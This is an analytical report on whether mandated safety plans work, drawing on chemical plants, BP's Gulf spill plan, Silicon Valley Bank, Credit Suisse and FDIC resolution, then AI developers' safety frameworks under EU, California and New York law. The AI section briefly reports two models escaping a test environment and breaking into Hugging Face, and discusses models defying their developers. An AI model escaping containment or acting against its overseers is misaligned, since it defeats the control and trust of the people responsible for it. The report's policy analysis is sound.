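Planning rules for chemical plants followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed more than 2,000 people. From 1992, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, required plants to analyse what could go wrong and write safer procedures. In 1996 the EPA finished a similar rule, which requires plants to list their hazardous chemicals, imagine catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a plan to prevent them.

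Insurance claims for damage in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. Coglianese and Lazer cite this as an encouraging sign, but it is weak evidence for either OSHA's rule or the EPA's. OSHA's rule did not exist for the first half of that period, and the EPA's arrived only at the end. Meanwhile, the industry's trade association had started its own safety programme, Responsible Care, which also required members to plan.

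Counting rare disasters is a bad way to measure whether a safety rule works, as the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* acknowledges. Suppose a country expects ten major chemical accidents in a decade, and a planning rule reduces the expected number to seven. There is still about a one in six chance that ten or more will happen, and the rule will seem to have failed. If the rule does nothing, it could still seem to have worked, because there is about a 22 percent chance of seven or fewer accidents. Serious accidents with AI models could pose the same problem, and a regulator would also have very few companies to compare.

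Planning takes time, although the best-known estimate of how much is oddly low. A participant at the Harvard conference guessed that paperwork for the EPA's accident rule takes close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. The rule covers more than 15,000 plants, so that is less than seven hours per plant. The guess may leave out most of the real analysis. If it doesn't, managers at many of these plants must spend little time analyzing possible catastrophes.

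### Firms that mean it and firms that don't

Robert Kagan and his colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and sorted their managers into types, from "true believers" who look for improvements to "environmental laggards" who resist even their legal duties. Coglianese and Nash report that the committed managers ran cleaner mills. This is a problem for planning rules, because a law that makes a firm write a plan can't make its managers care about it. A consultant at the Harvard conference said that companies that set up management systems because they want to run things well get better results than those that do so under pressure.

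In a related study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined American plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had formally committed to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it, as were plants that had made it under an explicit threat of penalties.

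The last finding weakens the case for attaching a penalty to every plan. A threat may lead a firm to make a promise it never meant to keep, or regulators may mainly threaten the firms that are least willing to change. Short and Toffel couldn't assign threats at random, so it is hard to be sure which explanation is right. A supervisor can partly avoid the problem by accepting a modest but honest plan without complaint and reserving penalties for firms that don't carry out their plans. The finding about close surveillance supports this approach, because it suggests that firms follow through when they expect somebody to check.

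Planning may also help most where few other rules apply. Richard Andrews and his colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had set up an environmental management system because a customer demanded it. Managers at those plants reported more improvement than others in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in air and water emissions, which the law already regulated. These results are self-reported, and saving energy pays for itself, but Bui and Kapon's result for technical assistance fits the same pattern. European banks already had to manage cyber risk under DORA, so the ECB's request for plans may have helped less than it would have in an unregulated industry. Plans might help more at AI developers, which face fewer rules.

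Voluntary programmes are especially easy to overrate. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined an EPA programme launched in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of those improvements had happened before the programme began. In another EPA programme, Performance Track, hundreds of companies promised to exceed legal standards in return for fewer inspections and public recognition, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Firms that volunteer for such a bargain are probably better run than those that don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the programme look more effective than it was.

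Coglianese and Nash conclude from this research that planning strategies can work, but that the results are "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Research on planning rules for AI is less advanced. Coglianese and Crum argue for such rules but don't evaluate one in operation. They compare the rules to a leash, which they note protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly.

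### Which features of a planning rule have evidence behind them

Rules that require planning differ in their other features, and studies have rarely varied one feature while holding the others constant. The Transportation Research Board complains that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal.

| Feature | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Mixed, and it concerns published pollution figures, not plans |
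| Regulator's approval in advance | Argument only |
| Required measurement | Indirect |
| Outside audit | A good trial of auditors who measured pollution, but no test of auditors who judge plans |
| Penalty for not carrying out the plan | Indirect, and partly conflicting |
| Expert help | One fairly good study |

Publishing information can embarrass managers. When the EPA released its first toxic release figures, some were shocked to find their company near the top of the list. But researchers disagree about whether publication reduced releases. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui's study of petroleum refineries, suggests that the figures worked mainly because state and local governments used them, and that people have overstated their effect. A public summary of a security plan would contain far less information than a pollution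 figure because it has to leave out anything useful to an attacker. It might help most if it included a few numbers that an official could later check.

Approval in advance should help when firms don't know what a good plan looks like. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect and the United States doesn't, so comparing contamination in the two countries would be a crude first test. But approval has a serious drawback when threats move fast. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a regulator with a long queue either locks firms into old plans or leaves every revision unreviewed for years. A bank that discovers a new kind of attack shouldn't have to wait for permission to change its defences.

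Conference participants liked to say that "what gets measured, gets managed". The meat and poultry results are consistent with this, because the Department of Agriculture tested for *Salmonella* and it fell, but the effect of the tests can't be separated from that of the plans. Bennear's study can't isolate the effect of measurement either, since the plants without a planning duty also had to report their releases. Bui's work on filing fees suggests that closer attention may at first change the reported numbers instead of the conduct.

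The evidence for outside audits comes mainly from the Gujarat auditor trial, which supports independent measurement of results. Judging whether a plan has overlooked something takes more expertise than taking a pollution reading, and is harder to repeat as a check. Howard Kunreuther, Shelley Metzenbaum and Peter Schmeidler proposed making firms buy insurance and letting the insurers inspect them, after pilot studies, because an insurer loses money if it misses a danger. Voluntary audits could help a supervisor even if the auditors are lenient, since a firm that refuses one may be worth inspecting.

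The case for penalties rests on theory and related evidence. When the EPA promised to make the Charles River in Boston fit for fishing and swimming, it also stepped up inspections and enforcement. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argue that the enforcement was responsible for much of the improvement. Gujarat's factories likewise ignored inspections that seldom led to a penalty. Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat counts against penalties. None of these studies compares a plan backed by a penalty with the same plan without one, which is the comparison a supervisor most needs.

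The evidence for expert help is stronger than its modest reputation suggests, and banks and AI developers would resist it less than any other feature. But a supervisor can offer it only if its specialists know something the firms don't, and helping firms takes up the same scarce hours as verification.

### Years of results and months of threat

Most of these effects built up over years, whereas the ECB gave its banks less than four months. Bui and Kapon followed plants for sixteen years and found that grants increased reported releases at first and led to a net reduction only within about four years. Participants at the Harvard conference expected the largest gains when a company next designed a product or rebuilt a production line.

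Some of this delay is specific to factories. A plant may have to wait years to replace a furnace, but a bank can repair an exposed server in days once it knows the server exists. Technical assistance may also work fairly quickly, since its effect in Bui and Kapon's study didn't depend much on how long the programme had run. Their figures are yearly, though, so they don't show whether the benefit took one month or ten to arrive.

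Writing an adequate plan can be slow. Most American fish processors still lacked one after three years, although their hazards were well known and the FDA had published detailed guidance. A bank or an AI developer planning against an unfamiliar threat in a few months will probably leave out something important. A supervisor should therefore expect to send some of these plans back and reserve enough specialist hours to read the second version.

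## Plans that met the rules and failed when needed

A supervisor can approve a plan that turns out to be useless. BP revised its Gulf of Mexico oil spill plan in June 2009, and the US government approved it. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling BP's Macondo well, killing eleven workers. BOEM, the federal agency that manages offshore leases, estimates that the well leaked 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, or about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days.

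### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) runs to 582 pages, some of which have nothing to do with the Gulf. The plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as sensitive wildlife, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. The plan also named a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert, and gave wrong or disconnected phone numbers for people who could help stranded animals.

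BP's claims about its equipment mattered more than the famous walruses. In a worst-case scenario for offshore sites, BP said its skimmers, which collect oil from the surface, could take up 491,721 barrels a day, about eight times what the well went on to leak each day. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) notes that another scenario in the same document gave the capacity as 339,207 barrels a day, and that BP had storage for less than 300,000 barrels. At the higher rate, the tanks would have been full in under 15 hours. On the most demanding day of the response, crews recovered about 27,000 barrels.

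BP also underestimated how large a spill could be. One of its worst-case scenarios, for sites more than ten miles offshore, was a total leak of 177,400 barrels (Denison 2010). The Macondo well leaked roughly that much every three days.

A reader could see that the two capacities differed, and that the storage was too small, without knowing anything about drilling. It's unclear how closely the Minerals Management Service, the regulator at the time, read the plan. PEER, a group of public employees who campaign on the environment, argues in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the errors suggest no regulator seriously read it. An official might instead have noticed the mention of walruses and thought it harmless. But PEER says the plan also contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, which is much harder to excuse.

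The regulator also had a reason not to scrutinize offshore drilling too closely, because it both oversaw the industry's safety and collected the government's revenue from it. The presidential commission on the spill called this a conflict of interest, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

Reading BP's response plan more closely would have helped only to a limited extent. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found in 2011 that crews had relied on booms, dispersants and skimmers, the same tools used after the Exxon Valdez spill 21 years earlier, and that these had a limited effect. If BP had corrected every phone number and capacity figure in the plan, it would still have had no quick way to close a well under 5,000 feet of water. A reviewer would have had to withhold approval until BP had one, which would have delayed a very profitable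 kind of drilling.

### Why organisations write fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke began studying spill plans after the Exxon Valdez accident. In the public library of Valdez, the Alaskan town where the oil pipeline ends, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls telling a former oil worker that the industry's plans read like "fantasy documents", his term for plans that promise more than anyone can deliver and replace experience with wishful thinking.

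For example, the Alaskan planners expected that, of 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100. That would mean recovering more than 60 percent of the oil. Clarke would call 20 percent a success, and he says no open-water response had ever achieved it. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup is possible, to huge spills.

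Clarke's main explanation, in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, is that such plans reassure organisations and the public by symbolising control, order and stability. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York, add that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems, to themselves as well as to others. A company that admitted it couldn't clean up a large spill might not get permission to drill. A regulator that accepted the admission would have to refuse permission or openly take the risk. An optimistic plan lets both avoid the problem. Clarke thinks the people who write these plans may well believe them.

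Clarke's examples include nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and giant oil spills, for which almost any plan would look poor. His account probably applies less well to a firm's routine work. A bank installs software fixes every week, so a supervisor can compare its promises with its record. The account is more worrying when a firm promises something it has never done, such as rebuilding all its systems after an attack.

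Lack of experience doesn't fully excuse BP, though. Clarke points out that a well in the Gulf had blown out in 1979 and leaked for nearly ten months after a similar safety device failed. BP's planners could have started from that event.

### Silicon Valley Bank's plan for finding cash

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that mainly served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 with $209 billion in assets. Federal rules required it to have a contingency funding plan, which sets out where a bank would get cash if its depositors suddenly withdrew their money. In November 2021 supervisors told SVB that its plan made unrealistic assumptions and that it hadn't tested its sources of cash enough. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its own review of the failure, finds that SVB had only partly fixed these faults when it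 failed 16 months later.

SVB did improve its stress test, and at the end of August 2022 the test showed that the bank would run about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days. SVB began to arrange more borrowing, but in October it also changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to examine them in a horizontal review of large banks in 2023, but SVB failed before they finished it.

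On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. SVB owned plenty of securities it could have borrowed against. But it had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's facility for lending to banks at short notice, couldn't move its securities there quickly, and hadn't made any test transactions. The Federal Reserve accepts that better preparation might not have saved SVB from such a large run. Still, one test loan would probably have exposed the problem while SVB had time to fix it.

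The supervisors found the right fault but didn't press SVB on it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* attributes this to a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus, and to a policy of reducing the burden on banks. SVB's earlier good ratings made a downgrade harder, and its profits were reassuring. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) notes that supervisors didn't downgrade SVB's overall rating until August 2022. SVB's directors often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

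A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed in part, arguing that SVB's supervisors were assertive enough, but about processes and minor risks, and that they didn't rank their demands by importance. The last point is a good one, since a bank with a long, unranked list of findings can make steady progress and leave the dangerous one until last. But the finding about contingency funding concerned exactly the weakness that hurt SVB in March 2023. The supervisors already knew about that weakness and needed to set a date for a test and insist on it.

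### A resolution plan that nobody had finished reading

SVB had also filed a resolution plan, which sets out how the authorities could wind down a failing bank, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) reports that SVB filed its first plan in December 2022. The FDIC takes about four months to review a plan, but SVB failed a little more than three months after filing. In the plan, SVB named no potential buyers and gave no detail on communicating in a crisis or on how much cash it would need. The FDIC staff who close failed banks received the plan on 9 March, the day before they had to close SVB.

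SVB's plan was of some use, as was the one from First Republic, a bank that failed in May. In *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, supervisors and finance ministries, calls the plans a helpful starting point for understanding the two firms. But the FDIC had no time to check whether it could rely on what they contained.

An earlier suspension contributed to the delay. In November 2018 the FDIC stopped requiring these plans while it considered changing the rule, and it didn't restore the duty for the largest banks until January 2021. The inspector general estimates that SVB would otherwise have filed its first plan in 2019. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, would have filed in 2021, but the FDIC never received a plan from it.

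When filing resumed, more than 20 banks had to submit plans on the same day, 1 December 2022. The FDIC branch that reviewed them had 28 of its 97 posts vacant. The ECB likewise gave more than a hundred banks the same deadline in 2026. Staggering the deadlines would help, starting with the most worrying banks. The FDIC could have done this because it had already put SVB on its watch list in April 2022.

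Shorter plans might help too. The American Banker opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork* argues that the FDIC probably hadn't finished its review partly because it had asked for too much information. The vacancies are at least as good an explanation, but the FDIC seems to accept part of the criticism. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that the FDIC intends to remove distracting or low-value requirements from the plans.

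### Why the Swiss set aside their plan for Credit Suisse

The plan for Credit Suisse was much better prepared, but the Swiss authorities decided not to use it. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had planned a "bail-in", which would have wiped out the bank's shareholders and turned some of its bonds into new shares. FINMA valued the bank twice, dealt with legal and technical problems with American and British authorities, and sent them near-final documents on Saturday 18 March 2023. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with a very large capital cushion, about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

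Instead, UBS agreed on Sunday to take over Credit Suisse. To make this possible, the Swiss government suspended the shareholders' right to vote on the merger and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses.

The authorities doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence. Credit Suisse was failing because customers were leaving and it was running out of cash, even though it still met its capital requirements. More capital would have made it safer, but customers might have kept leaving a bank whose business they no longer trusted. The authorities also feared that imposing losses on bondholders, a week after the American bank failures, could spread the panic. The 13 large investors interviewed for the Financial Stability Board's report were less worried. They had mostly expected a bail-in and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank.

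Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, gave another reason. She wasn't willing to let Switzerland experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Her objection would apply to the first use of any such plan, however good it was. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the people in charge would choose to carry out a plan, as well as whether they could.

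### What planning is worth when nobody follows the plan

The Financial Stability Board replies that the planning was still useful. Because of it, Credit Suisse could value its assets and report on its cash quickly, and FINMA already knew whom to call abroad. Officials had spent months drafting a law to let the government back emergency lending to a bank in resolution, so the government could introduce the backstop by emergency decree and use it to support the merger. FINMA also had a fallback in case the talks with UBS collapsed.

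These benefits seem real, but the board also concludes that the episode demonstrated the soundness of the international framework for winding down banks. The board is judging a framework that it wrote, and nobody carried out the plan. Its report also describes an unresolved difficulty. Staff at the US securities regulator saw legal challenges in turning bonds held by American investors into shares, and the regulator doesn't confirm in advance that a bank qualifies for the exemption it would need. FINMA had found an approach that it expected to comply with the law, but never used it.

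The board also concedes that the Swiss authorities had prepared too few options. They hadn't planned to sell the whole bank in a resolution because it was so large and complex, but they ended up arranging such a sale outside one. The Bank of England did better that month with SVB's much smaller British arm. Its preferred strategy was insolvency, but it also prepared for a sale, and HSBC bought the business for £1 after one weekend.

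The board's argument suggests testing whether a plan is a fantasy document by asking what the firm would still have if the expected scenario never happened. Planning can be valuable even if nobody follows the plan, but only if it produces something that works. Credit Suisse and FINMA had valuation tools, working contacts and a draft law. BP would have had a contact list with wrong numbers and an unreliable estimate of its equipment.

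### Bridge banks that the FDIC had practised setting up

Official inquiries usually follow failures, so they rarely describe a mandated plan that a firm rehearsed and then used successfully. One of the better-documented successes is a plan the FDIC wrote for itself. When a large bank fails, the FDIC can create a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that keeps accounts open while the agency looks for a buyer. Before 2023 the FDIC had prepared standard legal documents and a programme for finding executives. In 2022 its large-bank division also held staff exercises on topics including forming a bridge bank.

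The preparation helped in March 2023, when the FDIC quickly set up bridge banks for SVB and Signature and hired a chief executive for each. It sold most of Signature's business in about a week and SVB's deposits and loans in about two. The FDIC Office of Inspector General credits the standard documents and the executive search for much of the speed.

Other parts of the response went less well. The large-bank division had mostly practised alone, without the division that closes failed banks. Its staff had proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank in December 2022, but the FDIC hadn't held one by March. During the real failures, the two divisions duplicated work and sent the failed banks repeated requests for data. Some staff didn't know who the "executive lead" was or what that person could decide.

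The Financial Stability Board says that FDIC staff had well-defined roles. The inspector general's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on interviews and the FDIC's internal reviews of what went wrong. It suggests that an exercise mainly helps with the tasks and people it includes. But it doesn't prove that the exercises made the difference, since standard documents might have worked as well without them.

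The FDIC may also have become good at using bridge banks, which it should try to avoid. Travis Hill, as the agency's acting chairman, said that bridge banks are generally costly and undesirable, because these two lost deposits and value after the original banks failed. He criticised the rule on resolution plans for strongly favouring them anyway. An exercise can show that a team can carry out a plan without showing that the plan is a good idea.

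In 2024 the FDIC changed its rule to require large banks to periodically test some of the abilities they describe. One is the ability to fill an online "data room" with the information a buyer would want. The FDIC had said in 2023 that this ability would have been particularly helpful in all three American failures.

### Warning signs a reviewer could have seen

Reviewers could have spotted several of these problems in advance, mostly without much technical knowledge.

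| Warning sign | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Walruses in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico | Search for the same passages in other firms' plans |
| Capacity nobody has tested | BP's skimmers and SVB's access to emergency loans | Ask for the date and result of the last test |
| No owner or date | The FDIC's executive lead, whom no procedure said how to appoint | Ask who would take charge tonight, and phone that person |
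| Assumptions that every firm shares | The FDIC's expectation that large banks would fail slowly | Compare the assumption with the worst past case |

Copied text is a reason to check whether anyone adapted the plan. It isn't always bad, since firms with the same equipment may need the same instructions. BP's plan carries the copyright of a company called The Response Group, so a reviewer might have asked whether the same text appeared in other oil companies' plans.

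Naming an owner and a date doesn't guarantee that a plan will work. The first page of BP's plan names a manager with authority over it, a custodian and a date for the next review. Those people were responsible for the document, but a reviewer needs to know who is responsible for each measure and whether earlier deadlines were missed. SVB meant to expand its borrowing options by the end of 2022 and still hadn't finished in March 2023.

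Shared assumptions are the hardest sign to see, because a horizontal review mainly reveals firms that differ from the rest. The FDIC's guidance allowed up to 90 days for final preparations before a large bank failed, but with SVB it had one day. In November 2022 a senior FDIC official had warned that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and quickly, but the guidance still assumed more time. Supervisors had also criticised SVB for basing its assumptions about withdrawals on banks that weren't comparable, a practice that can make a bank look normal beside its peers even when it is wrong about its own depositors.

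SVB's record shows another warning sign, which a reviewer can see only by comparing versions of a plan. If a shortfall shrinks between versions, the reviewer should find out whether the firm raised more money or changed the calculation.

All these signs are easier to see after a disaster, and case reports can't show how often plans fail, because commissions don't review the plans of oil companies that had no spill. Suppose 10 of 100 firms have plans that would fail, and a careful reviewer would find at least one warning sign in 9 of those plans and in 30 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the plans with a warning sign (9 of 39) would fail. But an investigator who reads only the failed plans will find signs in nine out of ten and may conclude that they predict failure very well.

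A supervisor can learn the real failure rate only by testing plans that haven't failed yet. It could choose 20 plans at random, record the warning signs in each, and then have inspectors test one important measure at each firm. Twenty plans would give only a rough estimate, but they would begin to show which signs deserve a specialist's time.

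## Whether AI developers' safety plans and reports change what they do

Laws in the European Union and California now require companies that build the most advanced AI models to write safety plans, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In such a plan, usually called a safety framework, a developer says how it will test its models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a test finds one. Several developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, so there is already some evidence on what they achieve.

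### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act requires all makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation. Makers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

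California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American think tank's comparison of the three states' laws.

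| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Safety framework, which the developer reassesses at least yearly | Published safety framework with a yearly review | Much as in California |
| Routine report | A report on each model before release, with updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models | A public report at each release, and a summary of risks from internal use every three months | Much as in California |
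| Incident notice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start of enforcement | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Most routine reports are tied to model releases rather than fixed dates, so they arrive when the developer has something new to describe. The main exception is California's quarterly summary, which is also the easiest to weaken because a developer may propose another "reasonable" schedule.

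A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $900 million in Europe, but $1 million for a violation in California. California's fine applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single violation always costs less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A court case would also bring bad publicity, which may worry a company more than the fine.

### Enforcement so far

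The Commission's AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it.

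The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), but it has few firms to watch. If each person works 1,600 hours a year and the unit divides its time among a dozen companies, each company gets 4,800 hours. The Federal Reserve's supervisors spent about 1,500 hours a year on the average banking group. However, an average bank is much simpler to understand than a leading AI developer, and bank supervisors have had decades to learn what to look for.

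Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small team because an employee can point to the one document worth reading.

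The first test of these powers came from an incident that no developer had warned of in a filing. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By October the Commission was looking into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

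In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The last question resembles the ECB's request to banks, but it covers changes already made rather than planned ones, so the answers are easier to check. Uuk also describes an open letter to the European Council urging EU leaders to ensure that these requests lead to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

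The EU has meanwhile delayed other AI rules. Requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, although the result looks a bit like the trade. The delay also gives little direct help to the unit that evaluates advanced models, since national authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission a contact for that work.

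California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives the reports. Only the attorney general can seek fines. SB 53 is a pared-down successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to write rules under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology can instead recommend changes to the legislature. An AI regulator in California therefore can't respond to a new threat by ordering every developer to take a particular step, the way CISA ordered federal agencies to act over PHP.

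One early dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a plan that the developer wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court might accept that reading, but a company that drafts its own duties has little reason to draft them clearly, so a supervisor should probably settle such ambiguities when it first reads the plan.

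New York will put its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will know how to recognize when a company has neglected a finding. But the office has nothing to enforce until the law takes effect.

### Why developers write their own plans

Coglianese and Crum give the fullest argument for planning rules in AI. A plan can draw on what developers know about their own models and cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, whereas a single test before release covers one moment. They don't rule out fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

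Coglianese and Crum use a 2018 death in Arizona to illustrate what a plan might achieve. A self-driving test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That may be right, but the crash happened at night, so the need for such testing is much easier to see in hindsight.

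They also distinguish three ways an AI tool can go wrong. The company may want something harmful, it may mean well but train the tool badly, or the tool may defy both the company and the regulator. Plans seem best suited to bad training, because a careful company can find and correct its own mistakes. If the company's aims are harmful, it will write a misleading plan. If the tool defies the company, the plan's author may not know what the tool will do, a problem banks don't have with their servers.

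Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may produce their plans in a "pro forma manner" unless somebody audits them. Their evidence that planning rules reduce risk comes from factory pollution and food safety. It is little help in estimating how often an AI developer would write a pro forma plan, or in working out how an auditor would recognise one.

SB 53 follows similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early but may be too late to prevent harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that later laws can use, while public bodies check the companies' claims. By this standard, the law could succeed even if the first plans didn't change what developers do, as long as officials learned from them. But someone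 has to check the claims, and the report says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

### Developers who revise their own limits

One objection is that developers set their own limits and can change them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts California's SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed. That version would have required reasonable safeguards and banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53.

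Under SB 53, a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law punishes a developer for not following its current framework, so one that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite it and explain why instead of breaking it and risking a fine.

Anthropic rewrote an important safety plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic says it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest measures in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its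 models, some of which outsiders would review.

The company gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Some of the security measures the old policy would have required for future models looked impossible for one company to meet without government help, and governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped.

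The argument about competitors is serious, and it is also a good argument for regulation, since a rule that binds every developer removes most of the disadvantage of stopping. But it weakens the case for trusting voluntary limits. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and the dangerous models were still some way off. If a developer keeps a limit only until doing so puts it at a disadvantage, the limit doesn't protect anyone from the models the developer is most tempted to pursue.

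Like Anthropic, OpenAI has left itself room to relax its safety requirements. In April 2025 it revised its framework to say it might adjust them if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several developers have such clauses, one company's lapse could lead all the others to loosen their limits.

EU law is stronger on this point. The Act itself requires makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that weakens its framework can still be in breach. The AI Office would have to show that the weaker measures were inadequate, which takes specialists who understand the model. A supervisor with little time could start by comparing each new version of the framework with the last and asking about every limit the company loosened, as reviewers might have done when Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its stress test.

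### Scores for safety frameworks

Several groups grade developers' safety documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries. They work with SaferAI, a French non-profit that also helps write technical standards for AI. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for the risk they would accept, or said at what level of capability they would stop development.

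The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and most of the others got a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and it chose the indicators and the experts, so a company could fairly object that a critic designed the assessment.

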